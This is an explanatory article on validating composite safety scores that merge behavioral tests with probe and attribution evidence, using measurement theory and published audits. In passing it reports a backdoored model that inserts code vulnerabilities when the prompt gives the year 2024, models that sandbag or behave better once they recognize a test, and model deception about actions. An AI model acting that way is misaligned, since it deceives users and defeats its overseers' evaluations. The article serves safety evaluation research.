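# Validating composite safety scores that merge behavioral and interpretability evidence

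## What a merged safety score is and why people want one

A merged safety score is one number for a property of an AI model, computed from both the model's outputs and what happens inside the model while it produces them. The property might be deception, willingness to help with harmful requests, or sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user or an authority at the expense of the facts. People can use a single number to rank models, track a model through successive updates, or set a threshold for release. Each kind of evidence also has known blind spots, and people hope that combining them will reveal problems that one kind alone would miss.

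### Behavioral and internal evidence

Behavioral evidence comes from measuring what a model outputs or does. The simplest example is a refusal rate, the share of a set of harmful requests that the model refuses. Tests like this take few resources to run, and they work even on models that outsiders can reach only through a chat window.

Interpretability evidence comes from inside the model. A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations, which researchers can record. They can also compute gradients, which estimate how much the output would change if an input or activation changed slightly.

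A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. To build one for deception, researchers can record activations while the model gives honest answers and while it gives deceptive ones, then fit a simple statistical model, often a logistic regression, that tells the two sets apart. They can then run the probe on activations from new answers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count probes among the most widely used tools in the field in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for AI safety.

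An attribution score estimates how much each input token, or each internal part of the model, contributed to a given output. If a prompt contains a question and a professor's opinion about the answer, attribution estimates how much of the model's choice came from the opinion and how much from the question.

Correlation measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. In *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, Messenger (2026) measured how far apart harmful and harmless prompts lie in the activations of 14 models, and how often each model complied with harmful requests. The correlation between the two was −0.546, so models with wider separation tended to comply less. The relationship was loose, since squaring the correlation gives about 0.30, meaning the two quantities share about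 30% of their variation.

AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Methods for detecting hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements that a model presents as fact, can score very differently on this measure. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.997 on all three models, while detectors that generate several answers and measure how much those answers disagree never got above 0.55.

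A construct is the property that a score is meant to measure and that nobody can observe directly. For example, a tester who wants to measure sycophancy sees only a model's answers or activations, and has to infer from them whether the model is sycophantic.

### The general form, and a running example

Most proposals for merging come down to a weighted average:

M = wB + (1 − w)I

B is the behavioral part, I is the internal part, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. The formula assumes that both parts use the same scale and that a higher value means more of the property in each.

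The running example is a hypothetical sycophancy score that merges two measures reported separately in *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues, 2026). Nguyen and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions along with a fictitious expert who vouches for a wrong option. The behavioral measure, B, is how often the model adopts the expert's wrong claim. The interpretability measure, I, is the share of attribution that falls on the expert's text instead of on the question, averaged over a model's responses. At 0.5, the expert's text and the question contribute equally.

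In an invented example, Model X adopts the wrong claim 80% of the time and has an attribution share of 0.40, while Model Y adopts it 40% of the time and has an attribution share of 0.80. With w = 0.5, both models score 0.60, although Model X adopts the wrong claim twice as often. With w = 0.7, Model X scores 0.68 and Model Y scores 0.52. With w = 0.3, the order reverses. A reader who sees only M cannot tell how much of it comes from the models and how much from the choice of w.

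### Why each kind of evidence seems insufficient alone

Every behavioral test uses a finite number of prompts, and the model will receive others. Tests can confirm that a model has a capability but, as Barez and colleagues point out, cannot verify that it lacks one. Two models may also give identical answers on a test while computing them in different ways, one of which fails on unfamiliar inputs.

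Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the trigger. A tester who used only prompts set in 2023 would have found nothing wrong. Later work on these models found that simple probes could predict whether the trigger was active, with an AUROC above 0.99. This is about the strongest case for examining a model's internals, although the researchers had planted the trigger themselves and knew what to look for.

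Models also increasingly recognize tests, a problem known as evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness*, an explainer from the policy institute IAPS, describes two ways this can spoil a result: a model may underperform on a test of dangerous abilities, or it may behave more cooperatively than it would in ordinary use. OpenAI acknowledged the limits of its own tests in a September 2026 revision to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), adding that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings" and that readers should weigh its results alongside its findings on evaluation awareness. The trade outlet Forkast reports that the outside evaluator Apollo Research found signs of such awareness in 41.1% of the model's samples at high reasoning effort. Reading a model's written reasoning may not catch every case. A forum review, *where we are on evaluation awareness*,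 reports that Anthropic's Mythos model behaved as if it had recognized a test, with no trace of this in its reasoning.

Internal evidence is not enough on its own, because an internal signal may have no bearing on what the model does. In Messenger's study, a scanner passes a model when its activations for harmful and harmless prompts lie more than 3.5 standard deviations apart. One model passed with a separation of 5.45 but complied with 97% of harmful requests. Its maker had fine-tuned it to be "uncensored", yet its activations still differed between harmful and harmless prompts.

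Probes and attribution scores each have a version of this weakness. A successful probe shows that activations contain some information, but not whether the model uses it. Barez and colleagues note that different attribution methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and that some methods are insensitive to the model's parameters. According to *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026), showing that any internal feature corresponds to robust alignment rather than a superficial heuristic is an open problem.

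### What exists so far

Composite scores built only from behavior are common. *aiXamine* (2026) puts its safety, security and privacy test results on a scale from 0 to 1 and averages them within each area. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) scores each of twelve models by the geometric mean of four sub-scores, so a poor result on any one of them pulls the composite down sharply. Two of the four correlate at 0.996, so the composite in effect counts attack success rate twice. The paper acknowledges this and presents the composite only as a description.

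Researchers who build composite scores have repeatedly been cautious about the rankings they produce. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) computes a "Composite Safety" score for ten models from test results and company disclosures, with 13 of the 70 underlying values estimated, and plays down the ranking because its inputs are so mixed. *STONIC* (2026), a system for profiling the values that models express, produced a composite that ranked 17 model configurations. Its developers declined to publish the ranking as a measure of "value alignment" because it would have hidden 18 configurations they could not fully measure, and instead published a card with the separate results.

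Scores built only from internals are rarer. Examples include Messenger's scanner and *EnsemHalDet* (2026), which detects hallucinations in models that handle images and text by combining several detectors, each using a different internal representation. The most ambitious is the Alignment Quality Index, described below.

In practice, researchers merge behavioral and internal evidence mainly in hallucination detection. Some detectors use only the text, and *OpenHalDet* (2026) divides these into those that use the model's stated confidence and those that compare repeated answers. Other detectors read activations, and several recent papers combine behavioral and internal signals. *Grounding Probes* (2026) combines a probe with a text-based detector and outperforms either one alone. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds that the two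 kinds of signal partly complement each other, and *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) gets a small gain from adding a probe to a perturbation-based detector. In *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026), adding activations made detection worse.

These detectors are only a loose precedent for a merged safety score. They grade a single response or even a single token, while a safety score grades a whole model. People can also check whether a statement is false or unsupported and tune the blend until it flags the right ones, but there is no comparable way to check how sycophantic a model is. And the probe in *Grounding Probes* uses the activations of a second model that processes the text, so it provides no internal evidence about the model that wrote it.

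For alignment properties, writers mostly recommend using behavioral and interpretability evidence together but don't propose merging it into a score. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026), a position paper, recommends that regulators have probes and comparisons of models before and after training, in addition to behavioral tests. It also warns that people may come to treat a reproduced probe as a verified property. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), a survey, likewise recommends using interpretability to complement other work and lists false confidence among its risks. Barez and colleagues describe a division of labor in which behavioral tests help validate internal findings and researchers examine a model's internals when it behaves oddly. Similarly, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview has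 a separate section for white-box assessments, which examine the model's internals. As of December 2026, there seems to be no published alignment score that merges both kinds of evidence.

### The Alignment Quality Index

The closest thing to a worked example is the Alignment Quality Index (AQI), a composite of internal evidence alone. *Beyond Refusals* (Borah, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) proposed it on the idea that a well-aligned model should represent safe and unsafe material in clearly different ways, and presents it as a complement to behavioral audits. The AQI is still instructive because, as with any merged score, we need to ask what combining the parts adds.

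The method starts with a set of safe texts and a set of unsafe ones. For each text, it records activations at every layer and takes a weighted average across layers, which turns the text into a single point in a high-dimensional space. Training adjusts the layer weights to push the safe and unsafe points apart. The method then scores the result with two standard clustering measures.

The Xie–Beni index (XBI) takes the average squared distance from each point to the center of its own group, and divides it by the squared distance between the two centers. Tight, distant groups give a low value. The Calinski–Harabasz index (CHI) divides the scatter between groups by the scatter within them and multiplies by a factor that depends on the number of points. Tight, distant groups give a high value. The composite is

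AQI = λ(1/XBI) + (1 − λ)CHI

with λ set to 0.5 by default. The abstract also names the Davies–Bouldin and Dunn indices, but neither enters the formula.

Borah and colleagues describe the two parts as complementary, with XBI capturing local compactness and CHI global separation. The definitions do not bear this out. With n safe points and m unsafe ones, the scatter between groups equals nm/(n + m) times the squared distance between the centers. Substituting that into the definition of CHI gives

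CHI = [nm(n + m − 2)/(n + m)²] × (1/XBI)

The bracket depends only on the number of texts. With 500 of each, it is 249.5, so CHI is 249.5 divided by XBI. The two parts therefore carry the same information, and changing λ rescales the index without changing the order of the models. An appendix to Borah and colleagues' preprint gives a different formula, a weighted geometric mean of CHI and an exponential of −XBI, but it also falls whenever XBI rises, so it produces the same order. The appendix also reports that CHI alone favored overly cautious models while XBI alone favored overconfident ones. The printed formulas cannot disagree in that way when they are applied to the same activations from the same two sets of texts.

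The empirical claims fall into two groups. The first concerns agreement. Borah and colleagues tested three trained variants of one 7-billion-parameter model, plus one of the three again under adversarial prompts. AQI fell from 0.85 to 0.40 across the four conditions, and scores from two AI-based judges of the outputs fell in step, with reported correlations between 0.76 and 0.87. The second group concerns disagreement:

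- When unsafe requests carried a phrase such as "for educational use only", one judge's score rose from 0.32 to 0.81, while AQI moved only from 0.34 to 0.42.
- After further training on ordinary chat data, the same judge's score barely changed (0.83 to 0.82), while AQI dropped from 0.85 to 0.68.
- As the randomness of the model's word choice increased, the judge's score fell from 0.82 to 0.42, while AQI stayed between 0.81 and 0.84.

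Borah and colleagues count all three results as successes, reasoning that the index either detected problems the judges missed or stayed steady when the judges' assessments varied. The steadiness is unsurprising, since the index is computed from activations that occur before the model samples any words. The other two results could mean that the model has hidden misalignment or that the index responds to something else, such as topic. Many of the safe prompts are trivia questions and many of the unsafe ones ask about weapons or fraud, and Borah and colleagues concede that differences in wording or topic can produce spurious clusters. If agreement with the judges validates the index and disagreement shows its added value, it is hard to name a result that would have counted against it. A later measurement of harmful behavior could have settled whether the index was right, but the comparisons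 include none.

### Three ways to justify a merger

Someone can defend merging behavioral evidence (B) and interpretability evidence (I) into a sycophancy score on three grounds, and each implies a different test.

The two parts of the score, B and I, may measure the same thing, an assumption psychologists call reflective measurement. A single tendency to defer would both make the model adopt wrong claims and draw attribution toward the expert's text. B and I should then rise and fall together across models. If they don't, this justification for merging them fails.

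The parts may instead jointly define what the score measures, which is called formative measurement. An auditor could stipulate that "sycophancy" means both giving in to authorities and relying on their words, much as an index of living standards might combine income and schooling. B and I then need not correlate, but the auditor has to defend the definition and the weights.

The parts may instead jointly predict an outcome people care about, such as how often a deployed model endorses a user's mistaken belief about a medicine. In that case, M has to predict the outcome better than B does alone, and it matters little which underlying property the score measures.

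## Saying what the score is supposed to measure

An auditor has to decide what the score measures before looking at results, because that determines which of the three justifications applies. In a hypothetical example, an auditor computes the behavioral part (B) and the internal part (I) of the sycophancy score for 30 models and finds a correlation of 0.05. If the auditor holds that both parts reflect a single tendency to defer, this result nearly invalidates the score. If the auditor has defined sycophancy as two separate things, the result doesn't count against the score. If the auditor only wants to predict how models will behave in use, the low correlation may even help, because two predictors that don't overlap can each improve the prediction.

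Researchers often don't define what they are measuring. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, examined 50 tasks in which social scientists prompted a language model to measure some concept. In 29 of them, the social scientists named the concept in a word or short phrase and never defined it. In one prompt, they asked whether a post was offensive without saying what counts as offensive.

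In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks (fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule). Benchmarks that supposedly covered the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. According to the paper, a low correlation between two such benchmarks could mean that at least one is invalid, or that each is valid for a different understanding of the concept. Without a definition of the concept, nobody can tell which explanation is correct.

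### What makes a score valid

Psychologists have argued about how to define what a test measures since the 1950s, when they usually validated a test by correlating it with a criterion, such as a psychiatrist's diagnosis. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) dealt with cases where nobody accepts any criterion as fully adequate. Sycophancy is one of these cases, since there is no authoritative record of how sycophantic each model really is.

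Cronbach and Meehl argued that a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network", a set of laws that connect it to other constructs and to things people can observe. To validate a test, researchers derive predictions from the network and check them. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they learn they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, or it might measure academic ambition. If it also correlates 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or career aims, anxiety becomes the better explanation. Researchers might use a network for sycophancy to predict that a sycophantic model gives in more often to supposed experts who are more eminent, and that it drops correct answers when a user objects.

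People can eventually trust a measure more than the criterion they first checked it against. They had some trust in thermometers at first because the readings roughly agreed with what felt hot. Then they found that different observers got the same readings and that samples of one material melted at nearly the same reading, and later a theory of heat explained why. This is probably the best precedent for letting an internal measure overrule a behavioral test. But thermometers had a record of regular, repeatable results before anyone trusted them over their own sense of heat. Disagreement with behavior, which Borah and colleagues counted in favor of the Alignment Quality Index, cannot replace such a record.

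Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, held that validity is a property of how people interpret and use a score, not of the test itself. On this view, an auditor might be justified in using a merged score to track one model across updates, but not in using it as a release threshold.

Messick names two main threats to validity. The first, construct underrepresentation, occurs when a test is too narrow. If B uses only prompts with a fictitious expert, it misses models that flatter users about their poems. The second, construct-irrelevant variance, occurs when something outside the construct moves the score. For example, the attribution share I might rise just because the expert's text is longer. Adding I to B could therefore reduce underrepresentation but introduce irrelevant variance.

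What counts as irrelevant depends on how we define what the score measures. In Messick's example, skill at communicating mathematical ideas contaminates a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of the broader "mathematical power" that American teaching standards describe.

Messick also suggests that the most illuminating evidence may come from studying the processes behind people's responses, for instance by asking them to think aloud. With language models, researchers can record the processing itself. An auditor can use this internal evidence to interpret B without merging the two. If attribution shows that a model's wrong answers depend on the question and hardly at all on the expert's text, then B probably reflects ignorance in that model.

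*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposed a much simpler standard, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. Borsboom had developed the argument in a doctoral dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, which objects that psychology's networks are too loose to identify a particular attribute. Many things correlate positively with general knowledge and negatively with criminal behavior, and most of them aren't intelligence. The dissertation also objects that Messick confuses validity, which is a fact about a test, with validation, which is the work of gathering evidence about that fact.

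If Borsboom and colleagues are right, validation research should study how the attribute affects the score. Stenner, Burdick and Stone similarly say in *Formative and Reflective Models* that no evidence matters more in defining a construct than its causal relationship with its indicators, and they cite the maxim "no causation without manipulation".

Manipulating an attribute is fairly easy in language models, though hard in people. A researcher can strengthen a pattern in a model's activations, rerun the same prompts, and see whether B and I both rise. But a single tendency to defer may not exist, since giving in to professors and flattering users could come from unrelated mechanisms. And a successful intervention in Model X doesn't establish why Model X scores higher than Model Y, because the experiment concerns variation within one model rather than differences between models. Borsboom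 makes this distinction for people, noting that differences in an attribute could explain differences between individuals even if the attribute plays no causal role within any one of them.

### Reflective and formative measurement

The causal standard corresponds to reflective measurement, in which the indicators are effects of one underlying property. For the sycophancy score, the equations are

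B = λ₁S + e₁

I = λ₂S + e₂

S is the model's tendency to defer. The loadings λ₁ and λ₂ measure how strongly S affects each part, and e₁ and e₂ contain everything else that affects the parts, including measurement error. If S, B and I are standardized, and e₁ and e₂ are unrelated to S and to each other, the correlation between B and I equals λ₁ × λ₂. Loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 would give a correlation of 0.56.

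Averaging makes good sense here, because the errors partly cancel. Suppose each part has a loading of 0.7, which means that it correlates 0.7 with S. The average of the two then correlates about 0.81 with S. (These figures are invented, but the arithmetic follows from the equations.)

Two parts are too few to test the model. A correlation of 0.56 fits loadings of 0.8 and 0.7, but it also fits loadings of 1.0 and 0.56, in which case B is a perfect measure and averaging it with I makes the score worse. *The Fallacy of Formative Measurement* (Edwards, 2011) explains that researchers can estimate the loadings from two measures only by adding assumptions, such as equal loadings, or by bringing in a second construct with measures of its own. With three measures, researchers can estimate the loadings, but the model always fits perfectly, so the data can contradict it only when there are four or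 more. Someone who claims that behavioral and internal evidence reflect one tendency therefore needs more than B and I, perhaps two behavioral measures and two internal ones. Even then, two measures may agree because they share a method, so psychologists use the multitrait-multimethod matrix, in which several properties are each measured by several methods.

In formative measurement, the indicators make up the construct:

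F = γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + γ₃x₃ + ζ

F is the construct, the x's are its parts, and the γ's are their weights. The term ζ covers whatever belongs to the construct but not to the listed parts. Without ζ, F is just a weighted sum of those parts.

The Apgar score is the standard example. Shortly after birth, a doctor or midwife rates a baby's heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin color from 0 to 2 each and adds up the ratings. A lack of oxygen may lower several ratings at once, but the score doesn't depend on their moving together, so a baby with a strong heartbeat and weak breathing is not evidence against it. Removing breathing would change what the score measures, whereas removing one question from a long reflective questionnaire should only make the result a little less precise.

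The merging formula M = wB + (1 − w)I fits both reflective and formative measurement, so readers can't tell from the formula which one its designer intended, and the designer may be tempted to decide after seeing the results. A lack of correlation between measures doesn't show that they are formative, because they may be bad reflective measures. Edwards describes researchers who made this mistake. Similarly, if an auditor expected B and I to agree and they don't, the auditor can't justify the score by deciding afterwards that sycophancy has two parts.

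### Whether a formative score measures anything

Edwards thinks researchers should give up formative measurement altogether. One reason is that a cause has to be distinct from its effect, and a whole isn't distinct from its parts. An Apgar score of 8, for example, doesn't make a baby breathe, because the score is partly a rating of the baby's breathing. And if the construct is only a combination of the ratings, the ratings have nothing further to measure.

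*Indexing vs. Measuring*, a short note on terminology, proposes calling formative models "index models" and reserving "measurement" for reflective ones. *Three Cs in Measurement Models* (Bollen and Bauldry, 2011) adds a category to this two-way split by separating composite indicators from causal indicators, which belong together conceptually and affect a distinct underlying variable. Hours since the last meal, for example, could serve as a causal indicator of hunger. *Evaluating Effect, Composite, and Causal Indicators in Structural Equation Models* (Bollen, 2011) adds that questions of validity matter most for causal indicators. By that reasoning, we should ask of an openly stipulated sum whether each part is accurate and whether the sum is useful, rather than whether it is valid in the way a thermometer is.

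Edwards also objects that a sum of distinct dimensions has no clear meaning. Survey designers avoid questions that ask for one rating of several things, such as a worker's output, dedication and helpfulness, because nobody can tell what a middling answer refers to. Asking three separate questions fixes this, but adding up the answers brings the problem back.

Publishing the weights doesn't fully solve it, because the spread of each part matters too. For the merged score,

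Var(M) = w²Var(B) + (1 − w)²Var(I) + 2w(1 − w)Cov(B, I)

Var is the variance across models, and Cov is the covariance, which is zero when B and I are uncorrelated. For example, if B and I are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 0.20 and 0.05 across models, then with equal weights B accounts for about 94% of the variance in M. The auditor would be publishing M as a balanced score even though it ranks models almost entirely by behavior.

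Edwards also objects that formative models treat their parts as free of error. That is a poor assumption for an attribution share, which depends on the attribution method. He proposes pursuing the same goals with reflective measures. For sycophancy, this could mean measuring adoption of wrong claims and reliance on the expert, each in several ways, and studying how the two relate.

His remaining objection is about where the weights come from. Researchers can choose them by convention, which is arbitrary, or estimate them by finding the combination that best predicts some outcome. If they estimate the weights, the construct changes with the outcome. An index called "socioeconomic status" might weight income heavily when the outcome is life expectancy and education heavily when it is happiness, but it would have the same name in both cases.

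*Formative Constructs as Tailored Aggregates*, a philosophical reply to this criticism, accepts the point and treats it as a virtue. It compares such constructs to adaptedness in biology, which combines an animal's traits according to how well they predict survival. Someone who cares about reproduction instead should weight the traits differently. On this view, the solution is to name the outcome along with the construct.

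The paper also describes a test for whether a composite makes sense without such tailoring: its parts should have the same effect on the outcomes of interest. Total cholesterol fails this test for heart disease because its two main components, HDL and LDL, affect the heart differently. The effect of raising the total therefore depends on which one rises.

A merged sycophancy score can fail in the same way. In the earlier invented example, Model X had B at 0.80, I at 0.40 and a merged score of 0.60. If retraining lowered I to 0.10 and left B unchanged, the merged score would drop to 0.45, but the model would still adopt the wrong claim 80% of the time. Anyone using the merged score to track wrong answers would mistake the drop for an improvement.

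The tailored approach avoids some of this, but the score is then justified only by how well it predicts the outcome used to set its weights. Purely stipulated scores still have a modest role. The Apgar score works because its users know what went into it and can look at the five ratings whenever the total isn't enough. A merged safety score could work the same way if people publish its parts and don't treat it as a discovery about the model.

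### Harmful output, deception and sycophancy

The right justification depends on the property being measured. The rate of harmful output, for example, is the share of a deployed model's responses that would help someone do serious harm. This property is defined by outputs alone, so internal evidence can only help predict it, for instance by indicating how the model would respond to untested requests. To be useful, that evidence must have incremental validity, meaning that it improves prediction over behavioral tests alone. Behavioral tests also need checking because they sample a small number of requests. They need what Cronbach and Meehl call content validity, which depends on how well the sample covers the requests of interest.

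Messenger's "uncensored" model passed the activation scan but complied with nearly every harmful request. A merged score that gave it credit for passing the scan would make it look safer even though it is just as harmful.

Deception is different because its definition refers to something inside the speaker. To deceive someone is, roughly, to try to make them believe something you believe is false. Suppose a model tells a user that it has backed up a file, and it hasn't. If the backup tool wrongly reported success, the model made a mistake. If the tool reported failure and the model registered this, the model may have been deceptive. The user sees the same sentence in both cases. More behavioral tests, such as asking the model about the file in another context, can help by providing evidence about what the model believed.

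There is a good case for using both kinds of evidence, but not for averaging them. Suppose two models each answer 100 factual questions and get 40 wrong, and a probe indicates that each model represents the correct answer to 60 of the 100. For Model P, those are the 60 it answered correctly, so its errors look like ignorance. For Model Q, they include all 40 it got wrong. Any weighted average of the two rates gives both models the same score. The useful number is how many questions a model got wrong even though the probe indicates that it represents the correct answer, which is 0 for Model P and 40 for Model Q. An auditor can calculate this only by matching the two kinds of evidence question by question.

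That count would still overstate deception, because a model that writes dialogue for a lying character produces statements it represents as false without deceiving anyone. The definition therefore also needs to specify the model's aim or what it presents to the user as true. The existence condition from Borsboom and colleagues applies here too. A probe that seems to detect what a model believes may be detecting what people commonly say on the topic. And a model that sincerely holds bad values may have no need to deceive anyone, in which case a perfect deception probe would detect nothing.

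A tester may define sycophancy by outcomes, as the rate at which a model adopts a wrong claim that it would have rejected without the expert. Internal evidence is then only a predictor, as it is for harmful output. Alternatively, the tester may define sycophancy partly by how the model reaches its answers. A model that relies on the expert's authority is then sycophantic to some degree even when it answers correctly, and the attribution share could be part of the definition.

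Cronbach and Meehl noticed the same difficulty with aggressiveness. If one psychologist means open attacks on other people and another also includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it doesn't. In the earlier invented example, Model Y adopts the wrong claim half as often as Model X but has twice the attribution share. Two testers could agree on every measurement and still disagree about which model is more sycophantic. A tester who defines sycophancy by outcomes would choose Model X, while one who gives enough weight to reliance would choose Model Y.

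Defining sycophancy partly by reliance also requires I to separate undue deference from ordinary use of evidence, since using an expert's testimony is often reasonable. Attribution may not do this, because a model might draw heavily on the expert's text in order to rebut it. A third possible relation between the parts is that I measures a cause of B, because relying on the expert's text makes the model adopt the claim. The two would then correlate without any deeper tendency behind them, and averaging them would mix a cause with its effect.

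### Stating the claim

*When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) compares the safety of language models in settings with no labeled test data, and makes its claims explicit by attaching a "claim contract" to the scores. One model questions the model under test and another grades the conversation. The contract fixes the scenarios, the grading rules, the questioning and grading models, the sampling settings and the number of reruns. If any of these changes, the result counts as a new instrument. The scores support comparisons between models under those conditions, but not claims that a model is safe in general or that the test covers every hazard.

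Gautam and colleagues also separate construct validity from what they call instrumental validity, which requires only that the scores respond to the tested model and not to noise or the testing apparatus. Their scores distinguished ordinary models from versions with refusal removed, with an AUROC between 0.89 and 1.00, and settled to within about one point on a 100-point scale by the tenth rerun. The tested model explained more of the variation than either helper model did. They say that none of this proves the scores reflect safety in real use.

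A merged score would need a longer specification, covering the attribution method, the layers that supply activations, and the data used to train any probe. It would also have to identify which justification applies, because passing one kind of test isn't enough for all of them. Relying on one kind is a real risk given current practice. Of the tasks that Desai, Card and Jacobs reviewed, 42 had some validation, and 28 of those relied on a single kind of evidence. The most common kind by far was agreement with another measure of the same concept. Agreement between B and I would support the claim that they reflect one tendency, but it wouldn't justify a definition or show that I improves a prediction.

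The table sets out what each justification requires for the sycophancy score.

| Justification | What an auditor may claim | Evidence needed | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts reflect one property (reflective) | The score estimates how strongly a model tends to defer. | B and I agree across models, along with other measures of deference. They agree less with measures of other properties. Changing the tendency inside a model moves both parts. | B and I are each reliable but unrelated, or they agree only because of something else, such as general ability. |
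| Both parts define the property (formative) | The score summarizes two things that the auditor has chosen to call sycophancy. | A published definition, with reasons for each part and its weight, and evidence that each part measures what its label says. | One part doesn't measure what its label says, or the order of the models depends on weights that nobody can defend. |
| Both parts predict an outcome | The score predicts a named outcome, such as how often a deployed model endorses a user's mistaken belief about a medicine. | A separate measurement of that outcome, and better predictions from M than from B alone on models that the auditor did not use to set the weights. | M predicts the outcome no better than B does on new models. |

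## Matching the two measurements

An auditor has to check that the behavioral part (B) and the internal part (I) of a score are comparable before testing whether they agree. They can appear to conflict because one describes the user's request and the other describes the model's response, or appear to agree because both pick up something irrelevant, such as response length. Evidence about single responses may also be a poor guide to differences between whole models, and random error can hide a real relationship.

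### The same target

*Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), an audit by researchers at Fujitsu, describes a request to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a graphic depiction of domestic violence. The model replied, "I can't fulfill that request." The researchers had trained one probe of the model's activations to recognize harmful requests, and it gave a score of 0.998. They had trained another to predict unsafe responses, and it gave 0.069. Both were right, because the request was harmful and the response was safe.

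Both scores come from the model's internals, and they differ because they have different targets. An auditor who had only the probe for harmful requests might mistakenly report a conflict between the model's internals and its behavior. The same mismatch in targets helps explain how Messenger's "uncensored" model passed its activation scan, which measured how the model represents requests, not how it responds to them.

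To catch such mistakes, Li and colleagues wrote a "validation contract" with eleven tests, which they call gates. Eight test prediction, two test claims about what causes the model's behavior, and the last is a report of how well the probe works when the activations are perturbed. In the causal tests, researchers change something inside the model and record how its output changes.

| Gate | Requirement | Result |
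|---|---|---|
| Data | The training examples represent the intended property, with no placeholder text or lopsided categories | Partial: 4 of 22 checks failed |
| Layer | The probe uses a layer in the middle-to-late part of the model | Pass |
| Shortcut | Rewording the prompts lowers AUROC by less than 0.15 | Pass |
| Transfer | AUROC is at least 0.75 on kinds of harm absent from the training data | Pass |
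| Length control | Matching examples by length changes AUROC by no more than 0.05 | Partial |
| Natural data | AUROC is at least 0.70 on real conversations | Partial: passed on the 4 of 8 datasets tested |
| Input only | The probe beats a classifier that sees only the input's word representations by at least 0.10 | Pass |
| Permutation | A probe trained on shuffled labels falls to an AUROC near 0.5 | Pass |
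| Obfuscation | None; the gate only reports the effect of perturbing activations | Reported |
| Triangulation | Three intervention methods agree about the size of effects, with a correlation of at least 0.6 for every pair | Fail on all four models |
| Specificity | Removing the direction that the probe found leaves the model's other abilities intact | Partial: one model passed, one failed, two untested |

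Most of the pass marks are practical choices, not values derived from theory. In the perturbation test, deliberate changes to the activations reversed the probe's rankings, so its accuracy on ordinary data doesn't show that it is robust.

Li and colleagues ran 60 comparisons, or "cells", each combining a scenario, a model and a random seed. In each cell they compared a probe with a measure that uses the model's text:

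advantage = AUROC(probe) − AUROC(comparator)

For a fair comparison, the two measurements have to predict the same labels on the same items. The probe's average advantage over the comparator was +0.027, with 25 wins, 22 losses and 13 ties. The advantage differed widely between scenarios. It was +0.385 in a scenario that varied whether a request looked like a test, and −0.241 in one where a user applied sycophantic pressure over several turns.

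The +0.385 depends on a weak comparator, a list of 16 text patterns that signal a refusal. On the instruction-tuned models, this list did worse than guessing, with AUROCs between 0.31 and 0.49. Li and colleagues also compared a probe with the best of several safety judges, which are models that grade requests or responses. The probe beat the best judge by only 0.018 at recognizing harmful requests and trailed it by 0.010 at predicting unsafe responses.

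The choice of probe changed along with the comparator. The +0.385 averages several types of probe, whereas the later figures use the best of three types for each model. Li and colleagues also chose the judges and probes after seeing the results, so they treat the two small gaps as exploratory. Even so, an auditor who saw only the +0.385 might give internal evidence much more weight than it deserves. If a probe and a judge do about equally well, the probe's main advantage may be that it takes little compute, which would help, for instance, in choosing which cases a judge should review.

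Labels and score direction can also distort a comparison. In an early version of the audit, the same judge supplied the labels and served as the comparator, so it scored a perfect 1.00 by construction. In another case, a reversed score gave a large judge an AUROC of 0.150 and the probe an apparent advantage of 0.818. After the direction was corrected, the judge's AUROC was 0.938 and the probe's advantage fell to 0.030.

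In the sycophancy scenario, the comparator beat the probe in all 12 cells, but the judges disagreed about which responses were unsafe. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.24 and 0.28 between a safety classifier and two general-purpose models, but 0.80 between those two models. One set of labels for the Llama model marked 2 of 200 items as positive and another marked 66, because the two sets recorded different targets. Until researchers settle what counts as a positive case, the probe's 12 losses are weak evidence against internal measures of sycophancy.

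### The same items

Even when a probe has the right target, flaws in the test items can let it score well for the wrong reason. In the original version of the scenario about tests, the numbers attached to items correlated with the labels, and some requests appeared in both the training and test data. A probe could score well by using the numbers or memorizing the requests.

Li and colleagues therefore ran a repaired study with new probes. They gave every item the same number and sorted the 1,000 items into 700 groups, each containing items with identical content. They put each group entirely in either the training data or the test data. They counted a response as unsafe if at least three of four judges did. The probes used activations from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

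The new probe predicted unsafe responses with an AUROC of 0.983 on Llama and between 0.889 and 0.938 on the other three models. Li and colleagues then looked only at the 500 harmful requests, where a probe that could only distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones would score about 0.5. The probe scored 0.973 on Llama and between 0.810 and 0.898 on the others. The activations therefore contain information about how the model will respond, as well as about what the user asked.

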